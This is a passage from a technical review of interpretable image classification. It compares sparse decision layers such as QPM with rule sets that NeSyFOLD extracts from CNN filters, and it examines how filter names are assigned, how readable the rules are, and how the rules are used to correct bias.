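| Sparse layer, frozen features | 78.0% | 58.0% | 809 (CUB), 1,627 (ImageNet) | 5 |
| Q-SENN | 84.7% | 74.3% | 50 | 5 |
| QPM | 85.1% | 74.2% | 50 | 5 |
| CHiQPM | 85.3% | 75.3% | 50 | 5 |

With five features per class, retraining reduced the accuracy loss on ImageNet from 18 points to 2 or less. QPM did this with far fewer features in total and without graded weights, so its decision layer was more restricted than the one it outperformed. Some of the gain may come from the extra training and from an additional loss term that keeps the features in different parts of the image. Differences of half a point between the methods mean little, since the original Q-SENN paper reports 85.9% on CUB. *MonoQPM* (2026) reports that QPM does not improve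 significantly with more than five features per class, so the remaining gap to the dense layer probably has a cause other than that limit.

Retraining also changed what the network relied on. In one version of CUB, the background matches the species in the training images but not in the test images. On these test images, the dense network reached 39% accuracy and a sparse layer on frozen features reached 36%. Norrenbrock and colleagues reached 67% with Q-SENN. They attribute this to features that several classes have to share. A background that helps identify one species is of little use in a feature that must also fit others.

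The features became nearly binary without a loss that trains them to be. Norrenbrock and colleagues fit two bell curves to each feature's values and measure how little the curves overlap, with 100% meaning no overlap. The average on CUB rose from 74% in the dense network to 96% in QPM and 99.9% in CHiQPM, though the many values that are exactly zero may inflate CHiQPM's score. If each feature's values form two separate clusters, a threshold between them should lose little accuracy. Rounding the 50 features and measuring accuracy again would test this and show whether a fixed decision layer can replace the special losses that prepare filters for rules.

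### What a short sum gives up

QPM represents each class by five features that all count in its favour, so it cannot express "not". For example, if a bedroom photograph shows an open bathroom door, the toilet feature might have a value of 0.9 and the bed feature 0.8. With one feature per class, "bathroom" would get the higher score, while the rule "bathroom if toilet and not bed" would avoid the mistake. Q-SENN could also avoid it by subtracting the bed feature from the bathroom score, which would leave 0.1 for "bathroom" and 0.8 for "bedroom". But Norrenbrock and colleagues removed such negative evidence in QPM because they argue that it makes a model much harder to interpret.

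Sums can't express exceptions that apply only in certain combinations. None of their conditions is strictly necessary, because a strong response from one feature can make up for another that is missing. To check a prediction, a reader has to compare the sums for all the classes. If each non-zero weight is counted as a predicate, there are 1,000 predicates on CUB and 5,000 on ImageNet.

Comparing two particular classes is easier. QPM's Rottweiler and Doberman classes share four features and differ in one that responds to the head. When a Doberman's head was out of view, the model classified the dog as a Rottweiler. A reader could have predicted this error from the two classes' feature lists.

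Graded scores also preserve information about close calls that is lost when scores are reduced to bits. CHiQPM can return all the classes that share the strongest features with the top class, instead of a single class. For a cowbird whose red eye is hard to see, it returns several black birds. These more coherent sets are somewhat larger than those from a standard method that ignores shared features. To include the right species 90% of the time on CUB, they average 1.7 species per image, compared with 1.3 for the standard method.

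These accuracies cannot be compared directly with those on the Places subsets, because the networks, the images and the number of classes differ, and for CUB the researchers crop each photograph to the bird. Some of the room classes in P10 also overlap, whereas each bird belongs to only one species, even if species may be hard to tell apart. The design depends on having many classes, because Norrenbrock and colleagues use fewer features than classes so that each feature has to be used for several. With the two classes of P2, 50 features and five per class, bathrooms and bedrooms would not have to share any features, and each feature could become a detector for one class. A fair comparison would train QPM and NeSyFOLD on the same network and the same 50 or more classes.

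### Rules from larger models

Some work from 2026 applies rules to much larger networks, usually without retraining them. *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (2026) starts with a large model for images of the digestive tract and extracts 35 rules that classify image patches as normal or abnormal. A typical rule classifies a patch as abnormal if the patch has high similarity to one learned example and low similarity to another. Each rule has at most six conditions, and together the rules reproduce the classifier's decisions exactly. This is possible because the classifier already uses these similarity levels to decide, so the rules only write out its existing decision process.

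Fidelity is harder to achieve when the rules come from outside the classifier. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) tests 12 pretrained networks on artificial images for which the correct rules are known. Two versions of one network both classified more than 94% of the images correctly, but the method found the right rule for 94% of images with one version and only 54% with the other. A network can evidently classify images correctly without features that match the concepts in the rules. For a weak ResNet-50, the selected rule implied the correct class 85% of the time, while the classifier alone was correct 39% of the time. But on photographs of bees, the rules were less accurate than the classifier for all 12 networks.

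Similar methods exist for text. *J-Miner* (2026) recovers compact rules from language models trained as classifiers. It also describes an earlier system, NEUROLOGIC, that applies a threshold to neurons and builds rules from them, much as NeSyFOLD does with filters.

Other systems use a language model to write the rules. In *Concept-RuleNet*, by Sinha, Xiong and colleagues, a vision-language model first lists what is visible in a sample of training images. A language model then turns these concepts into rules, such as one for a type of white blood cell that requires dark-stained nuclei and certain granules. For a new image, a vision-language model estimates the probability that each condition holds. A rule's score is the lowest probability among its conditions, and a class's score is the highest score among its rules, as in Gödel logic.

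The predicates then have readable names from the start, but no training connects them to the decision. The final score is a weighted average of the rules and a black-box prediction. In one example, the black box assigned 48% to the correct cell type and the rules assigned it 95%, which was enough to correct the answer. Sinha and colleagues report an average gain of 5% over earlier systems of this kind. Since the black box contributes to every prediction, that figure doesn't measure how accurate the rules are alone.

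*Think-Verify-Revise* (2026) adds a feedback loop. The language model Llama 4 Maverick proposes a rule about the objects in a set of images, a trainable logic network scores it, and the language model receives the score before proposing another. Like Logic of Hypotheses, the method searches for the rule itself, but it uses a language model instead of gradient descent. The loop stops when a rule scores at least 0.95 on the test set. Because the test images help choose the rule, its score on them can't show how well it would work on new images.

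## What a short rule set explains

Papers on rule extraction usually treat a smaller rule set as more interpretable. Padalkar and colleagues justify this in the NeSyFOLD paper by citing human experiments from Harvard and Google, which the 2025 paper on the sparsity loss also cites. Those experiments used rules about moods, weather and symptoms, which any reader understands. The conditions in rules extracted from a CNN refer to filters, so a reader also has to know what each filter responds to.

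### What slows readers down

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, wrote sets of rules by hand and varied one kind of complexity at a time. The rules recommended food or medicine for imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants saw the rules and three facts about an alien, and answered three kinds of question:

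- Simulation: which recommendation fits the rules?
- Verification: does a given recommendation fit the rules?
- Counterfactual: would the answer change if one of the facts changed?

The researchers recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and analysed the answers of 367. They excluded most of the others for failing practice questions. The table shows how many seconds each change to the rules added to the time people took to answer correctly.

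| Change to the rules | Medicines | Recipes |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| One more term in each recommendation | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| One more new concept | +6.0 | +5.9 |
| Writing concepts out in place instead of naming them | −13.0 | −7.9 |
| One more repetition of each condition | +1.9 | +0.9 |

A new concept here is a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules, such as "calm, or nodding in sunny weather". Going from one new concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added 8 or 9. Both effects of new concepts were statistically significant for medicines and for recipes. The effects of length were significant for only one of the two, which was recipes according to the paper's text but medicines according to its printed p-values. Repetition made no significant difference.

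None of these changes significantly affected how often people answered correctly. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so any difficulty probably made them slower, and had already excluded people who struggled with the practice questions. Participants did rate longer rules as harder to use.

The study therefore supports using rule-set size as a rough measure of reading time for sets of up to ten lines. It doesn't show that people misunderstand longer rules, and it doesn't show whether anyone could read the 418 predicates that NeSyFOLD needed for traffic signs.

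Each repeated predicate also adds to a rule set's size in full, although repetition hardly slowed the people in the study. ERIC's rules for P2 were almost twice the size of NeSyFOLD's but used fewer distinct filters, so they may be easier to follow than their size suggests.

Exceptions may be more of a burden. FOLD-SE-M gives each exception its own name and defines it in a separate rule, much like the named concepts that slowed participants most. The preprint of the NeSyFOLD paper, by Padalkar and colleagues, prints a rule set for bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens with 12 class rules and 14 exceptions. To apply the first rule, a reader has to work through this chain:

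```
kitchen if cabinet1_wall1 and not ab4 and not ab5
ab4 if not cabinet4 and not ab3
ab3 if cabinet9_wall13 and not ab2
ab2 if bed3 and not ab1
ab1 if not bed7 and cabinet2
```

The exception ab5 has three more conditions. Padalkar and colleagues argue that the interpreter's printed justification makes long rule sets less of a problem for an expert who wants to check one decision. The justification helps less with understanding the rule set as a whole.

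### How a filter gets its name

Names such as "cabinet1_wall1" come from an automatic procedure. Townsend and colleagues named ERIC's filters by looking at images, which takes a lot of work. NeSyFOLD instead uses segmentation masks from ADE20k, a collection of photographs in which people have marked every pixel with the object it belongs to:

1. For each filter in the rules, it picks the ten images with the highest norms.
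2. It enlarges the filter's feature map to the size of the image and keeps only the region where the filter responds.
3. For each concept in the mask, it computes the share of the kept pixels that belong to the concept.
4. It adds up these shares over the ten images and rescales the totals so that they sum to 1.
5. It names the filter after the concept with the highest score and any others whose scores are within a set margin of it.

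Padalkar and colleagues give the example of a filter that scores 0.5 for cabinets, 0.4 for doors and 0.1 for drawers. With a margin of 0.1, the filter is named "cabinets1_door1", but with a margin of 0.05 it would be just "cabinets1". The numbers in the names distinguish filters that share a concept, so the next filter for cabinets becomes "cabinets2".

The paper calls the score "intersection over union", but its formula divides by the kept region alone, not by the union of that region and the object. This favours large surfaces. Suppose a filter's region has 1,000 pixels, of which 300 cover an entire toilet and 700 fall on a wall of 20,000 pixels. The formula gives the wall 0.7 and the toilet 0.3, so the filter is labelled a wall filter. True intersection over union would give the toilet 0.3 and the wall 0.03. This may be one reason the rule set for bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens contains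 15 numbered walls.

Padalkar and colleagues measured the quality of the filters' names in two rule sets for each of three data sets, one with Elite BackProp and one without. For test images that the rules classified correctly, they examined the filters whose activity made a condition in the applied rule true. A filter's name counted as correct for an image if a person could see at least one of the concepts in the name within the region where the filter responded.

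By this measure, names were more often correct with a larger margin. This is expected, because a larger margin also produces longer names, and a name counted as correct if any one of its concepts was. Filters trained with Elite BackProp had more accurate names on average, even though those names contained fewer concepts. Training for sparse activity therefore has an advantage besides shorter rules.

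The test covers only filters that were active, so it can't detect when a filter misses the object it is named after. If a bed filter is active on 600 of 1,000 bedrooms and no bathrooms, and a bed is visible each time, its name would score 100%. But "not bed" would also be true for the other 400 bedrooms, and many of the extracted rules depend on "not" conditions.

### Twelve beds and fifteen walls

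In the same rule set, twelve filters have "bed" in their names. A photograph can activate one of them and not another, so "not bed3" doesn't mean that the room has no bed. Another rule set in the preprint, for bathrooms and bedrooms after Elite BackProp training, has an exception that requires "wall3 and not wall2". This makes no sense as a statement about a room. It could make sense if the two filters respond to different kinds of wall, but the difference isn't clear from their names.

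The rule set for the same two classes without Elite BackProp contains these consecutive lines:

```
bathroom if not bed3
bedroom  if not bed3
```

The interpreter checks the rules from the top, so the second line can never apply. It still adds to the size of the rule set, and a reader who read only that line would conclude that a missing bed indicates a bedroom.

Names with several concepts have the opposite problem. The filter "sink1_toilet1_wall5" may respond to a typical corner of a bathroom, or it may respond to sinks in some images and toilets in others. Padalkar and colleagues allow several concepts per name because earlier work had found that one filter can represent more than one concept. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, which is mainly about transformers, attributes this to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons,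 so that each neuron takes part in several features and each feature spreads over several neurons. If the same happens in the last layer of VGG16, no list of one-filter names can be fully accurate.

A stricter test would check names on new images, including images that lack the named concept. Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, ran a test on new images with four CNN architectures and five sets of agricultural photographs. Their system uses measurements such as edges and texture to derive a logical description of the image patches that activate a neuron. They then used a significance test and Cliff's delta to check on held-out images whether the neuron's activity was associated with the described property. Cliff's delta compares every activation in one group of images with every activation in another,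 and equals the share of pairs in which the first is higher minus the share in which it is lower.

Of 48,013 neuron-property pairs, 27% passed the test on new images. The rate was 40% in the middle of the networks and 12% in deep layers. These results show how often a plausible description can fail, but they don't estimate how many NeSyFOLD names are wrong, because deep neurons may respond to objects that measurements of texture can't describe. Checking a bed filter this way would be easy, since the ADE20k masks already record which photographs contain beds.

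### Rules that only restate the class

Training can also shorten the rules by turning filters into class detectors. With the best strategy in the 2025 paper, the rules for 43 traffic signs had only 43 predicates. A rule such as "stop sign if filter 12" is easy to read, but it explains little if filter 12 is just a stop sign detector, because the reader still doesn't know whether the network used the red colour, the eight sides or the letters.

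In the extreme case, any classifier can have a perfect rule set. For each class, define a predicate that is true when the classifier chooses that class, and write one rule:

```
bathroom if classifier_chooses_bathroom
```

The rule set's size equals the number of classes, its fidelity is 100%, and it loses no accuracy. Good values on all three measures therefore don't guarantee that a rule set explains anything. That depends on what its predicates mean, which none of these measures captures.

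The sparsity loss pushes filters towards this extreme because their target is 1 on every image of their class. Suppose a toilet is visible in 70% of bathroom photographs and the threshold is 8.8. A norm of 12 then gives a penalty of 0.04, and a norm of 6 gives a penalty of 2.86. A filter that reaches 12 when it detects a toilet and 6 otherwise has an average penalty of 0.89 on bathrooms, compared with 0.04 for a filter that reaches 12 on every bathroom. The loss therefore falls if a toilet filter learns to recognise bathrooms without toilets, but this makes the filter's name less accurate.

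A rule set that described each sign by three conditions, such as a red border, a triangular shape and a particular symbol, would have 129 predicates. Judged by size, it would look three times as bad as the one with 43, although the reader would learn far more from it. Methods such as QPM, which require classes to share features, partly avoid this problem.

The objection is strongest for traffic signs. On the other datasets, the same training strategy produced between 1.6 and 6 predicates per class, so some rules must combine filters or some classes must need several rules. Even there, some of the extra conditions may only correct a class detector's mistakes.

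### What the top images can show

The image regions that the filters highlight are some evidence against this objection. For bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens, Padalkar and colleagues took the first filter that must be active for each class's first rule to apply, and laid its feature map over the three training images that activated it most. Bathroom filters highlighted toilets and sinks, bedroom filters beds, and kitchen filters stoves and cabinets. This was true even for the network trained with the sparsity loss alone.

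These pictures are useful evidence against some shortcuts. If the bathroom filter responded to a watermark or the shape of the image border, the overlays would probably have revealed it. But each filter has only three pictures, while each class has about 4,000 training images. The three with the highest norms are likely to be unusually clear, so they give little information about images near the threshold, where the bit is most likely to be wrong.

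More importantly, a detector for bathrooms would highlight toilets too, because toilets are among the best clues that a room is a bathroom. To tell the two kinds of filter apart, a researcher would need different photographs:

| Photograph | Toilet detector | Bathroom detector |
|---|---|---|
| Bathroom with a visible toilet | active | active |
| Bathroom without a visible toilet | inactive | active |
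| Toilet on display in a shop | active | inactive |

The most strongly activating images in the 2025 paper come from the first row, where both detectors behave alike. The second row would be easy to test with the ADE20k masks. Many filters would probably fall between the two columns.

Another test is whether the predicates can be used for a new class. In the 2024 paper, Padalkar and colleagues suggest that a person could write "beach if sand and water" to add beaches to a model without retraining it. This would work only if the existing filters detected sand and water wherever they occur. Filters that each detect a whole class, such as desert roads or streets, would not help. Training that ties each filter more closely to one class therefore makes this kind of reuse less likely to work.

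### Class information behind a concept's name

A related problem arises in concept bottleneck models. These models first predict values for concepts chosen by people, such as "bed" or "desk", and then predict the class from those values alone. Designers train the concept values with labels, so the names are meant to be accurate from the start, but a value can still contain information about the class that its name doesn't suggest.

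For example, bedrooms and hotel rooms both contain beds. If the network learns to output 0.95 for "bed" on bedrooms and 0.85 on hotel rooms, the final layer can distinguish them by whether the value is above 0.9. The model then appears to decide by whether a bed is present, even though both rooms have one.

Rounding removes this particular signal, because both values become 1. A graded value can encode many more distinctions than a bit, which can encode only one. This is an advantage of rules over weighted sums, and of the 2025 method's nearly binary outputs.

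Rounding doesn't guarantee that a bit means what its name suggests. The network could set "lamp" to 1 for every hotel room, whether or not the room has a lamp. Ten bits allow 1,024 patterns, more than enough to encode ten classes even if the bits don't match their names. Training with concept labels discourages this, but NeSyFOLD has no such labels during training. Its sparsity loss trains the bits directly on the class, so they are meant to carry class information, which would be a flaw in a concept bottleneck model.

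*Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers* (2024) studies the same gap in networks that pass symbols to exact rules. In its standard example, a network reads two handwritten digits and a rule adds them. If the digits are 3 and 5 but the network reads 2 and 6, the sum is still 8. The rule and the answer are correct, but the symbols are wrong. The paper defines symbol correctness as agreement between the symbols a network produces and the true ones, which accuracy on the final answer doesn't measure.

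One can check a digit by looking at the image, but there may be no true value to compare a filter with, since nobody specified in advance what filter 145 should detect. Checking whether a symbol is correct first requires a definition of the concept, for instance that "toilet" should be true exactly when the mask contains a toilet.

### Two models to explain

A rule set can explain the original CNN or the neuro-symbolic model, and these uses need different evidence. To explain the CNN, it needs at least high fidelity. When the rules predict "bathroom" and the CNN predicts "bedroom", the rules can't explain the CNN's prediction.

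The clearest failure is the CNN trained with the sparsity loss alone, because the rules extracted from it rarely agreed with it. Padalkar and colleagues therefore describe those rules as a stand-alone model that doesn't follow the CNN.

Even when a rule set agrees with the CNN, the dense layers may reach the same class from other filters. A researcher could test whether the CNN relies on the filters in a rule by switching them off, as Liang and colleagues did with their plane filters, and seeing whether the CNN's prediction changes. If it did, the rule set would be much better evidence about the CNN than one that merely agrees with it.

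The rules need no fidelity score as a description of the neuro-symbolic model, because they are its last step and define exactly how it maps bits to a class. If a rule requires filter 54 to be active, changing that bit has a predictable effect. This is an advantage over dense layers, whether or not the filters have good names.

But the rules explain only the last step exactly, and the convolutional layers before it remain opaque. A wrong prediction may be easy to trace to filter 54 but impossible to explain, because nobody knows why the filter was active on that image. The labelled rules can hide this. In a rule set from the best 2025 strategy, one predicate is named "wall3_cabinet2", but the name doesn't specify which combination of wall and cabinet it refers to.

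### Correcting a network with its rules

If rules reveal what a network relies on, people should be able to use them to correct it. Padalkar, Ślusarz and colleagues (2024) try this with a system called NeSyBiCor in *A Neurosymbolic Framework for Bias Correction in Convolutional Neural Networks*. Their running example is a CNN that distinguishes desert roads from streets. One extracted rule classifies an image as "desert road" if it contains sky. A person may consider this a bad reason, because streets also have sky above them and the rule could fail on photographs from another source.

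The correction has five steps:

1. A person lists the concepts that should and shouldn't count in favour of each class. In the example, sky shouldn't count for desert roads, and road shouldn't count for streets.
2. For each filter that has an unwanted or wanted concept in its name and counts in favour of the class, the system finds the ten images that activate it most. It flattens the feature maps for these images into lists of numbers and averages them.
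3. It averages the lists of all filters for the same concept, such as "sky1" and "sky2", to obtain one vector for the concept.
4. It retrains the CNN with the usual classification loss and a second loss that makes the filters' outputs less similar to the vectors of unwanted concepts and more similar to those of wanted ones.
5. It extracts a new rule set and checks whether the rules now respect the person's list.

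Padalkar and colleagues tested the system on several subsets of Places. They report that the new rules largely satisfied the constraints and were more interpretable, with very little loss of accuracy. So the names were accurate enough to guide the training in roughly the intended direction, which is better evidence that they are useful than a low predicate count.

It is less clear that the CNN stopped using the sky. The concept vector is an average of feature maps, so it records where in the image the filters respond, not what they respond to. Suppose each feature map had two rows of two cells. A sky filter might produce 4s in the top row and 0s in the bottom row, while a treetop filter produces 3s in the top row and 0s in the bottom row. Their cosine similarity is 1, so a loss based on it would treat the treetop filter as a sky filter. It would also miss a filter that responded to sky reflected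 in a puddle.

The check in the last step also has a weakness, because it relies on the same procedure that named the filters. After retraining, a filter named "mountain" could still respond to sky, or the dense layers could use sky through filters that don't appear in the rules. The rules would then satisfy the constraints even though the CNN was still biased.

Some biases may never appear in the rules as named concepts, so a person reading the rules couldn't object to them. Dalal and colleagues found that networks more prone to classifying plants by their surroundings didn't have more neurons whose descriptions held up on new images. On photographs of cassava, where this bias was high, only 19% of the descriptions held up, the lowest rate of the five sets.

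Testing the CNN on photographs that break the unwanted link would give a more direct answer. A researcher could crop the sky out of photographs of desert roads and collect photographs of streets under a wide, clear sky. A CNN that relied on the sky would make more mistakes on both. Comparing its mistakes before and after NeSyBiCor would show how much of the bias the retraining removed, without depending on the filters' names.
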